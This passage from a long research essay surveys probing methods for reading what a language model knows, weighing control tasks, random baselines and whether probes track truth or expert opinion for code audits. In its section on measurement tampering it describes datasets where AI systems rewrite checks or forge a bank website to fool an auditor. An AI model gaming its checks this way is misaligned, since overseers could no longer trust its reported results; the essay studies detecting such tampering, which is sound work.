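| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
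| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The ordinary linear probe has a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate on real tags, but it learned arbitrary ones almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe gives better evidence, although 71% on arbitrary tags is still a lot of memorisation. Using smaller probes or fewer training sentences increased selectivity and reduced accuracy only slightly, which is encouraging for a linear probe trained on 50 labels.

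Shuffling labels separately for each example is a much weaker check. When *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this on a task with three possible answers, its probes averaged 33.2%, almost exactly chance. But even a probe that had memorised every training label would score near chance on new examples, because what it memorised wouldn't apply to them. The result helps rule out mistakes in the testing procedure, but it doesn't measure what the probe can learn.

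Selectivity is also ambiguous, because control accuracy depends partly on how clearly the activations identify each word. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the representation may therefore contribute to the control task even though the labels are random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation.

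### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that reading the concept and learning the task are a false dichotomy. Their argument uses mutual information, I(T; S), which is the number of bits by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about T. Let T be the correct label, S the input text and R the activations that the model computes from it. Processing a text can't add information about its label, so

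I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

If different texts always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the text from the activations, so processing loses no information either and the two sides are equal.

If a program's text determines whether an attacker could swap the file, then the activations of almost any network that processes the text also contain the answer, even if the network has learned nothing. A perfect probe would recover the answer from any of these networks. Asking whether the activations contain the information is therefore nearly pointless. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex.

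That advice doesn't suit someone with 50 audits, who needs the answer to be easy to extract from the model's activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that representations can differ in how easily a probe extracts the answer, and they recommend that researchers study this instead, though they don't offer a measure of it. This mattered in their own experiments, where they estimated how much more information about parts of speech BERT's activations contain than a fixed vector for each word. In theory the difference can't be negative, but several of their estimates were, because the probes had limited data.

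Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks for penalising memorisation. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves the word-tag control almost perfectly by returning each word's tag from the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. People also memorise much of what they know about words, so Pimentel and colleagues ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising. The objection is fair for grammar, but in a search for latent knowledge it matters a great deal whether the model or the probe did the memorising.

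Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had already proposed a measure that takes ease of extraction into account. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. One version, the online code, sends labels in blocks and refits the probe after each block:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next block)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe fitted to the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next block. This resembles the sum of losses in excess description length, but it applies to a probe on frozen activations and doesn't subtract the final test loss.

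Suppose 80 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The first block takes 10 bits to encode. If the real labels are easy to learn, the later blocks might take 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label, which adds 5 + 6 + 8 = 19 bits for a total of 29. Arbitrary labels might take 1, 0.8 and 0.3 bits per label, for a total of 10 + 10 + 16 + 12 = 48 bits. The two probes could end up equally accurate, but the one trained on arbitrary labels would need more examples to get there.

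Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, before the model takes context into account, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). A word always has the same random tag, but its real tag can depend on the sentence. The description length, measured with an online code, was much longer for the random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173. On the next layer, it was 515 kilobits against 96. Description length also gave more consistent results than accuracy when they changed the probe's size or random seed.

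This measure fits the two-step proposal well because it favors probes that learn from few labels. With 50 audits, however, the whole code can't usefully exceed 50 bits, and a few surprising programs could change the result considerably. Averaging over many random orderings of the audits would be sensible, although it can't correct for an unusual set of programs.

### Untrained networks and random directions

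Another way to judge a probe is to compare it with one fitted to an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) made this comparison using trained text models and an untrained network of the same kind. With all the available labels, probes on the untrained network were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained model for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for a finer set of grammatical categories. With 1% of the labels, they were less accurate than probes on any of the trained models, and than guessing each word's most common tag.

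Probes identified nearby words better from the untrained network than from any of the trained ones. Zhang and Bowman conclude that, with enough labels, probes on the untrained network could memorise combinations of words and their tags. A good result is therefore more convincing when labels are scarce, as long as there are enough to measure it.

Truth probes fitted to an untrained model can score close to chance. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) fitted four kinds of probe to statements about which class an animal belongs to. On Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, while on the trained model it was 1.0 for all four. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on something the model had learned in pretraining. It is easier to show with this task because neither the animal nor the class reveals by itself whether a statement is true.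 With code, a single risky function name might predict a flaw, so a probe on an untrained model could score well above 0.5.

Training a network sometimes adds almost nothing to a probe's score. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network trained to design molecules. A probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate useful molecules, so training had worked, but the probes couldn't detect what it had learned.

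*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing results with randomised networks as well as with chance. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper also proposes other baselines, such as partly trained networks, because each tests something different. For the two-step proposal, a probe on a randomised network would show what probing can do without pretraining, and a probe on the base model would show what it can do without the cheap labels.

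A random direction is an even simpler baseline. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, examined contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe to contrast pairs without labels. The method rewards probes that give the "yes" and "no" copies of a question opposite truth values. Roger tested the method's random starting directions without training them, and their average accuracy was 75% on some easy datasets.

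The scoring raised their accuracy somewhat. The method can't tell which end of its direction means "true", so the evaluation reverses all the answers if accuracy is below 50%. On 100 test questions, this would raise a useless probe to about 54% on average, so most of the advantage must have come from the activations. When the difference between true and false answers accounts for much of the variation in a set of activations, many random directions will pick it up.

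Collin Burns, who developed the method with colleagues, replied that going from 75% to 95% still cuts errors by a factor of five. He also doubted that random directions would be that accurate on most models and datasets. Both points seem reasonable, but a probe's score is hard to interpret without the random-direction baseline. Roger also found more than 20 directions, all at right angles to one another, that were about as accurate as the first one the method found, so high accuracy doesn't single out one direction as the model's representation of truth.

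### Rich random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why probes can do so well on untrained networks. If a network's features are random waves, each computed as cos(w·x + b) with random w and b, then a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth function of the input x. A linear probe can therefore succeed on a wide enough random network, even though the network has no special representation of the concept.

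In a simulation, researchers passed two hidden quantities through random waves and then through a small neural network. Once the network's width reached about 100, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly from a network with random weights, about as well as from a trained one. The researchers propose three further measurements to distinguish a representation organised around a concept from a rich set of features that happens to let a linear probe read the concept.

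Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's input and output, using the concept to predict the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the activation vector, z(x) is the value of the concept, and W and μ give the best linear prediction of f(x) from z(x). The result is the share of all variation in the activations that the concept explains linearly. A single concept can explain at most the share along the activations' most variable direction, and r independent concepts can explain at most the share along the r most variable directions.

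A probe can be useful even when the raw R²_rev is low. In the earlier toy example, training moved the averages for flawed and sound programs to +1.5 and −1.5 along one coordinate. If all 4,096 coordinates have independent noise of variance 1, safety explains 2.25 of a total variance of 4,098.25, so R²_rev is about 0.0005. A probe on that coordinate is still right 93% of the time. The ceiling is only 3.25 / 4,098.25, and R²_rev is 69% of it.

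Spectral concentration measures whether the concept appears among the directions in which activations vary most. The calculation keeps the leading directions, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each direction's variation that the concepts explain linearly. For a single concept, this is the squared correlation between the concept and the leading direction. The third measurement, transfer, tests a probe fitted in one setting on another with the same concept but a different surface appearance.

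Kutluozen and colleagues applied all three to DINOv3, a pretrained image model, using drawings of people and animals in two visual styles. The concepts were the figures' positions:

| Measurement | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in positions that a probe predicts | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration, top 32 directions | 0.17 | 0.02 |
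| Correlation of predicted and true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same correlation, new style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The probe's advantage on the pretrained model was therefore real, but the positions explained only a modest share of the model's activations. The size of the advantage also depended on the probe, because a better-chosen penalty on large weights raised the random network's score from 0.33 to 0.66. Kutluozen and colleagues place the model between a random set of features and a representation organised mainly around the positions.

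All the real models in this study process images, so its numbers may not carry over to language models. A low score can rule out that the chosen concepts linearly dominate the activations, but a high score doesn't establish that they do. There is no obvious reason for truth to dominate a general language model's activations, so a low score wouldn't be surprising or necessarily bad. Testing whether scores rise after training on cheap labels would be more useful for the two-step proposal, but this is difficult when audits are scarce. If the same 50 examples were used for fitting and scoring, even a meaningless yes-or-no label would appear to explain about 2% of the variation by chance, far more than safety actually explains in the toy model.

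### A control task for the two-step proposal

Fifty yes-or-no audits contain at most 50 bits of information, so the final probe can't learn a complicated task from them. The fine-tuning in the first step could learn one, because it may adjust millions of parameters to fit 10,000 cheap labels. A control task that retrains only the final probe wouldn't detect this, so the fine-tuning and the probe should count together as one large probe on the base model.

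The control could attach arbitrary labels to entities, in the way Hewitt and Liang attached tags to words. For factual statements the entities might be cities. For code they might be software libraries, provided that each program mainly uses one library and each library appears in several programs. Nobody seems to have run this test on the two-step proposal, but it could work like this:

1. Toss a coin for each library to label it "safe" or "unsafe".
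2. Replace each program's cheap label with its library's arbitrary label. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, reverse 20% of these labels at random.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on them, with the same settings as before.
4. Replace the audit labels with the arbitrary library labels, this time without errors, and fit the same kind of probe at the same layer.
5. Measure the control's AUROC on held-back programs, scoring it against the arbitrary labels, and subtract it from the AUROC of the real procedure on real labels. Do this for familiar libraries and for libraries that appeared in neither training step.
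6. Repeat with new coin tosses, since ten libraries could match the real labels fairly well by luck.

Suppose the real procedure scores 0.90 on familiar libraries and 0.86 on new ones, while the control scores 0.93 and 0.50. Selectivity on familiar libraries is then −0.03, and the 0.90 is weak evidence because memorising libraries could have produced it. Selectivity on new libraries is 0.36. The control should score about 0.50 there whatever the probe's capacity, because nothing in training predicts new coin flips. The real procedure's 0.86 is the useful evidence, since memorised library labels can't help on new libraries.

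A second control would catch a probe that has learned only which libraries often contain flaws. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's activations would recover a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could similarly do well just by recognising their position. The study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and retrained the probes. The original probes beat the retrained ones in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Shuffling audit labels within each library would likewise preserve the library's rate of flaws but remove any information about which programs have them.

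If the real procedure worked on new libraries and clearly beat the shuffled control, it would have found a general property that helps to predict the audit labels. This wouldn't show that the base model knew about the flaws before fine-tuning, and only causal tests could show whether the model uses the property. The property also might not be safety, because if untidy programs usually have flaws, a probe for tidiness could pass all these checks. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about truth probes fitted to cases where the true answer is always the one the model was told to give. More tests on similar cases can't tell the two apart, so the test set has to include cases where they differ.

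## Whether the probe has found truth or something that accompanies it

An auditor who suspects that a probe detects untidiness can test it on tidy programs that have flaws. A similar test doesn't work if the probe tracks what a careful specialist would say about a program, because the auditor would need correct labels for programs that careful specialists get wrong, and those labels would have to come from a careful specialist.

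This is the problem that Christiano and colleagues raised about reporters. For a probe, the argument runs as follows:

1. Trusted labels exist only for programs that specialists can check.
2. On those programs, the true answer and the answer a careful specialist would give are almost always the same.
3. A language model may represent both, since it has learned to predict what specialists write as well as how programs behave.
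4. Fitting a probe uses only activations and labels. If truth and specialist opinion are both linearly readable, a probe for either one fits the labels equally well, and so does a mixture.
5. On programs that specialists can't check, truth and specialist opinion can differ.

So the labels alone don't determine what the probe measures on the programs that matter most. It could still measure the truth there, but only because of something other than the labels.

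*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists other properties that could coincide with truth on labelled data, such as being both true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. Trusted labels can rule out some of these. If specialists find flaws in several programs that hurried reviewers approved, a probe that tracks the reviewers' opinion will fit the specialists' audits badly. But the audits can't rule out that a probe tracks the opinion of the best judges available, because those judges wrote the labels.

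### Whether truth wins by default

A linear probe reads the activations after the model has computed them, so what it finds depends on how prominent each feature is in those activations. The reply that truth should be the simpler feature therefore doesn't show that the probe will find truth. Truth depends only on the program, while predicting a specialist's verdict also requires understanding the specialist's limits, but this is a difference in how much the model has to compute.

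Suppose one activation averages +1.5 for flawed programs and −1.5 for sound ones, as in the earlier toy example after training. Another averages +b when a specialist would call the program flawed and −b when a specialist would call it sound. Both have independent noise with standard deviation 1. The specialist's verdict always matches the truth on audited programs, so a difference-in-means probe weights the two activations in the ratio 1.5 to b. For a flaw that specialists miss, the probe's average score is proportional to 1.5² − b², which is positive only if truth is the more prominent feature (b < 1.5).

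| Size of the specialist-opinion feature | Accuracy on audited programs | Accuracy on flaws that specialists miss |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 96% | 76% |
| b = 2 | 99% | 24% |

The second probe does better in testing but much worse on the cases that matter. The reply therefore depends on whether truth is usually more prominent than the things that accompany it, which is an empirical question.

Early evidence came from contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that Roger examined. For each question, it minimises

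[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

where p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probe's outputs for the "yes" and "no" copies. The loss is zero when one output is 1 and the other is 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special status here. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question mentions a banana. A probe that gives 1 to the "yes" copy and 0 to the "no" copy when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has the lowest possible loss.

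They then tested which property the method finds, using film reviews and Chinchilla, an older 70-billion-parameter model. When they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. When they instead inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, then predicted her wrong answers.

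Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the experiment with Alice's stated opinion, the probe may have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word Alice had used, rather than her opinion. Under either explanation, it found something more prominent than the right answer.

Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all their experiments. This makes sense because Alice's opinion was often wrong on the labelled examples, so a probe that tracked her opinion would have fit the labels poorly. The problem is harder when Alice is right on every labelled question but wrong on some of the others, like the specialist in the code audits. Researchers can create such cases by training models with two personas.

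### The negation test

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes trained on labelled statements can also detect something that accompanies truth instead of truth itself. They trained probes on Llama 30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities, chemical elements and other subjects, then tested the probes on a subject left out of training. The probes were small neural networks with three hidden layers, so they could combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

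The probes' accuracy on ordinary scientific facts was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, but it fell to 37% to 41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". If negation had no effect on the probes' outputs, accuracy on these versions would have been about 18%, so it had some effect, but the probes still did worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

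Probes may not keep failing on negated statements, since negation caused Laubrock's probes almost no trouble. But researchers could identify the failure only because they knew whether the negated statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that refining the training data can eliminate some of the properties that accompany truth, but that eliminating all of them would require including sentences we can't label reliably.

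### From easy questions to hard ones

If a probe has found truth, it should keep working when the questions get harder. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on easy questions helps with hard ones. They measured difficulty in several ways, including by school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They mainly used Llama-2-70B, which they trained with up to ten examples in the prompt, or with 160 examples to fine-tune a low-rank adapter or fit a linear probe.

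The measure of success was the share of the gap on hard questions, between the untrained model and the model trained on hard questions, that training on easier questions recovered. With examples in the prompt, this share was between 70% and 100% across the six human measures of difficulty. On college science questions, training on much easier questions recovered less of the gap, with 74% for eighth-grade questions and 57% for third-grade questions.

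When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard question cost twice as much to label as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy questions usually gave a linear probe better accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard ones. Training on easy questions also worked better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Someone buying audits may therefore get a better probe by paying specialists to label 50 simple programs they are sure about than 25 difficult ones.

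Experts know the answers to college science questions, so a probe that read what an expert would say would pass this test as easily as one that read the truth. The results do count against some other possibilities, such as the probe reading what a schoolchild would say. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings might not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, and that some of the test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data.

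Transfer between subjects has a similar limit. A 2024 comparison on Llama-2-13B-chat covered about 1,500 probes, fitted with eight methods on 18 datasets at ten layers, and each probe was tested on every dataset. From the middle layers onward, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy available on datasets they weren't fitted to. The best probe, which recovered about 93%, was a difference-in-means probe fitted to questions about the topic of a text, and such questions are not an obvious source for a general truth direction.

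These figures overstate how well the probes transferred, because each is a probe's accuracy divided by the best accuracy any probe achieved on that dataset. If the best probe on a yes-or-no task reaches 62.5%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, scores 80%. Still, probes fitted to news topics or film reviews wouldn't transfer this well if they detected only features of those subjects. Bao and colleagues likewise found that probes fitted to simple statements transferred to harder multiple-choice questions. Both results suggest that models have something like a general representation of correctness. Neither shows whether the probes track truth or informed opinion, because people wrote the labels for every dataset and a probe that tracked informed opinion would transfer just as well.

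### When measurements stop matching the truth

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment very close to the two-step proposal. They studied cases where an AI system interferes with the checks on its work, and built four datasets, each with several automatic checks per example. The checks are always right on a trusted set of simple examples, but on a wider, untrusted set they sometimes all pass even though the outcome is bad. The task is to rank these "fake positives" below the real positives.

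One dataset turns the diamond story into short Python programs. A program puts a diamond object in a list, a robber and a protector act on the list, and three checks test for the diamond's shine, hardness and name. In a fake positive, the robber might take the diamond while other code leaves a rock of the same hardness and rewrites the other two checks. Another dataset has stories about AI systems with a profit target, and some of these systems plan to fool the auditor with a forged bank website.

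In one of their methods, Roger and colleagues trained a model to predict the checks on both sets, froze it, and fitted a new linear probe to the trusted examples. This is the two-step proposal with the check results as cheap labels, and they compare it to Kirichenko and colleagues' retraining of the last layer. On the stories, probes fitted to the trusted set had an AUROC well below 0.5, so they ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. A probe fitted with correct labels from the untrusted set was almost perfect, which shows that the truth was linearly readable but that fitting probes to about 420 trusted examples had picked out the wrong direction.

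This is the most direct evidence against relying on trusted labels from easy cases, though it comes from a model with only 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers also made the two sets very different. The trusted stories used simple language, while the untrusted ones included AI systems that made real profits by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering.

A better method by Roger and colleagues treated examples where some checks passed and others failed as evidence of tampering, and fitted a probe to distinguish them from trusted examples. This worked best on the stories, though it was still far from perfect. Programs on which hurried reviewers disagree might play a similar role in the code audits, but only if the reviewers sometimes notice a flaw, since they won't disagree about one they all miss.

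On the diamond programs, four techniques clearly beat the simplest baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on correct labels. On the hardest dataset, which was also the one most like the code audits, no technique was significantly better than the simplest baselines. Its trusted examples were functions of at most four lines, and the task was to find longer functions that passed their tests but were wrong. Roger and colleagues attribute this result mainly to the model, which had 2 billion parameters and could predict the test results only moderately well. Current models are far better at code, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

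### Misleading cues in maths, politics and code

The most thorough test of these problems so far is *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a study that Roger also worked on. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, their own summary of it, describe the aim as steering models towards truthful answers on tasks that people can't supervise. They assume access to a base model, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of a much easier one. They compared these methods on Llama 3.1:

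| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | The question alone, or with randomly labelled examples |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Examples labelled by the model's own earlier answers |
| Random probe | A random direction |
| Contrast-consistent search | Unlabelled contrast pairs from the hard task |
| Principal component probe | The direction in which unlabelled contrast pairs differ most |
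| Easy-label probe | Correct labels for comparisons of two numbers |
| Combined probe | The number comparisons and the unlabelled pairs together |
| Ensemble | A weighted vote of many random or principal component probes |
| Ceiling | Correct labels for the hard task |

The easy-label probe matters most here because it uses trusted labels from cases people can check. It was trained only on statements that one number was larger than another, so the test tasks were very different from its training data.

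For the first test, Canavan and colleagues took school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added a misleading cue to one solution chosen at random. When the cue was a professor's endorsement, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. A likely explanation is that the model represents agreement with an expert more prominently than it represents punctuation. That is worrying for the code audits, where labels can't rule out that the probe is tracking an expert's opinion instead of the truth.

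Another test used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, every method except the ensembles of principal component probes matched the political labels more closely than the accuracy labels. This includes the easy-label probe, which was trained on number comparisons. Those contain no politics, so their labels couldn't have taught the probe to ignore political leaning. Similarly, on online comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels more closely than the labels for sexual explicitness, which was the intended target.

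These results undermine the hope that truth is usually the most prominent feature. They are somewhat less damaging for a probe trained on trusted labels from the same task, because those labels could cover accurate statements from both political sides. The supervised ceiling shows how much such labels help, but in practice nobody would have them for cases that humans can't check.

### Rare flaws and questions without answers

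Canavan and colleagues also tested what happens when harmful examples are rare, using sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training data from 50% to 99% and 100%. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports that, with 99% or 100% safe examples, only the easy-label probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Its score couldn't depend on the share of safe sequences because it never trained on the commands.

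A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers was fairly good at recognising malicious commands, which is encouraging for the code audits. With the 8-billion-parameter model, however, its AUROC was only 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 on balanced data. The dataset may also contain an unintended clue, because a weaker model wrote at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones. The easy-label probe couldn't have learned this clue from its labels, but its direction might still happen to respond to the weaker model's style.

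Canavan and colleagues attribute the unsupervised methods' poor performance on commands partly to prominent features such as answer length. Imbalanced training data did less harm in some other cases. When the maths training set contained only wrong solutions, contrast-consistent search and the principal component probe did at least as well as with balanced data, but they did much worse when it contained only correct solutions. The researchers had expected trouble in both cases because, when every claim has the same truth value, subtracting the average activations of the "yes" and "no" copies should also remove much of the information about truth.

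The last challenge was a set of questions without an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or low scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. They measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the maths problems:

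½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. If the averages are equal and the variances are 4 and 1, the result is 2/2.5, or 80%. If the method is equally confident on both kinds of question, the result is 50%. Every method without correct labels for the hard task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, and some probes learned to separate maths from politics.

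Whether a program is safe can also have no definite answer, for example if it depends on who will use the program, and a probe might still give it a confident score. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes, combined with conformal prediction, a method for controlling how often the set of answers a classifier gives leaves out the right one. This seems better suited to such questions than a forced yes or no. But conformal prediction's usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, and programs that nobody can audit may not.

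Combining methods helped only in some cases. The ensembles of principal component probes avoided the political cue, but ensembles didn't solve the problem with toxic comments. Adding easy labels to contrast-consistent search was no more dependable. Canavan and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so they didn't test whether fine-tuning on cheap labels before fitting the probes would have made the right feature more prominent. The two-step proposal could do better than these methods if its first step strengthened the model's feature for truth, or worse if it strengthened the feature for the reviewers' opinion.

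### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma (2026) argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can capture truth in general, however good its labels. The argument adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. A counterexample is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe classifies it as true and true if the probe classifies it as false, so the probe is wrong either way, regardless of which model it reads or how it was trained.

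Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps with some of these sentences. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, then x = 1 − x, so a score of 0.5 is consistent. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" still has no consistent score, because a score of 0.5 or more makes it false and a lower score makes it true.

Jansma also tested the argument on a real probe, fitted to 120 sentences with Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, but its scores on the paradoxical sentences followed no sensible pattern. It correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone wasn't the cause.

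The argument is sound, but it has little bearing on ordinary factual claims because it needs a sentence whose truth depends on the probe's own output. Whether an attacker can swap a file between two steps of a program doesn't depend on any probe, so the argument doesn't rule out a probe that is right about every such flaw. The exception would be a program that ran the probe on its own code and misbehaved only if the verdict was "safe". Its author would need access to the model and the probe, and an auditor would probably find such a program suspicious. Errors on ordinary sentences are a more practical concern than paradox. Jansma's probe made its only mistakes on the 36 ordinary sentences in arithmetic.

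### When cheap and trusted labels share errors

So far, we have assumed that the trusted labels are correct but cannot separate truth from specialist opinion. If specialists make mistakes, the labels favour a probe for their opinion over a probe for truth, just as flawed labels favour a reporter that imitates people. Suppose specialists audit 50 programs and miss flaws in two of them. A perfect probe for truth would match 48 of the labels, or 96%, while a perfect probe for specialist opinion would match all 50. Testing on held-back audits with the same error rate would give the same scores. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise point out that inaccurate labels can favour a probe that reads what people commonly believe.

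The danger grows if the reviewers who provide the cheap labels miss the same flaws as the specialists. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of flaws and specialists miss 5%. If their mistakes are independent, both groups label only 2% of flaws "safe". If the specialists miss only flaws that are also too subtle for the reviewers, both groups label 5% of flaws "safe", which is every flaw the specialists miss. Fine-tuning on the reviews may then make human opinion more prominent, as when b rises from 1 to 2 in the toy example, and the audits can't correct this.

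The probe may also be confident about these programs. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, warn that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its weak teacher's blind spots. Sending only low-confidence programs back to specialists could therefore miss the worst errors, and the specialists might repeat those errors even if they reviewed the programs.

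The best protection is to get some trusted labels from a source that makes different mistakes from the specialists. A specialist could read a program and record a verdict, and a second team could then try to break into it. If the attack succeeds on a program the specialist called safe, the developers have a correct label for a case where truth and careful opinion differ. Flaws discovered after the model's training ended, in programs that specialists had approved, would serve the same purpose. Even a dozen such cases would make a useful test set, because a probe for specialist opinion should get nearly all of them wrong. However, the set would include only flaws that somebody found, and a failed attack wouldn't prove that a program was safe.

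## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe could correctly identify flaws that specialists missed even if the information it reads has no effect on what the model writes. Later layers may not use the direction that the probe relies on. Probing shows only that information is present in the activations. To find out whether that information affects the output, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes.

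Whether the model uses what the probe reads matters for the proposal's fifth claim, that the reading tracks what the model believes. It also matters for one of Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge, because a feature that no later computation uses can't be part of the explanation for why the model does well at its own task.

### Three ways to change an activation

Each method replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and token with a new vector h′, then runs the rest of the model's computation.

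- Adding a direction: h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way it goes.
- Removing a direction: h′ = h − (w·h)w/‖w‖², which subtracts the part of h that lies along w.
- Swapping: h′ is the activation that the model computed at the same place for a different input.

Suppose activations have two entries, the probe's direction is w = (2, 1), and one program has the activation h = (3, 1). Removal goes as follows:

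1. w·h = 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7
2. ‖w‖² = 2² + 1² = 5
3. h′ = (3, 1) − (7/5) × (2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4)

The new activation has no component along w, since 2 × 0.2 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0. Removing this component from every activation makes the probe give every program the same score. If the model's answers don't change, the model probably wasn't relying on w.

Adding a direction to a model's activations tests whether the output responds to it, while removing the direction tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ because adding a large multiple of a direction may change the output even if that direction normally contributes little, and removing a direction may have no effect if the same information is available elsewhere in the activations.

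### Making a model treat false statements as true

The best-known evidence that models use a truth direction comes from experiments on Llama 2 models by Marks and Tegmark (2023) in *The Geometry of Truth*. They first gave a model a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, to label TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", stored the activations, and copied them one at a time into the run with the false statement.

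Three groups of activations changed the answer. The first, at the city's name, probably encoded which city it was. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model had already computed its answer. The third was on the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark suspected that this third group stored whether the statement was true, so they fitted their probes there.

They then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. The test statements gave English meanings for Spanish words, while the probes had learned from other subjects, such as which country a city is in. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus the average probability of FALSE. The effect of the intervention on false statements is

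(D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

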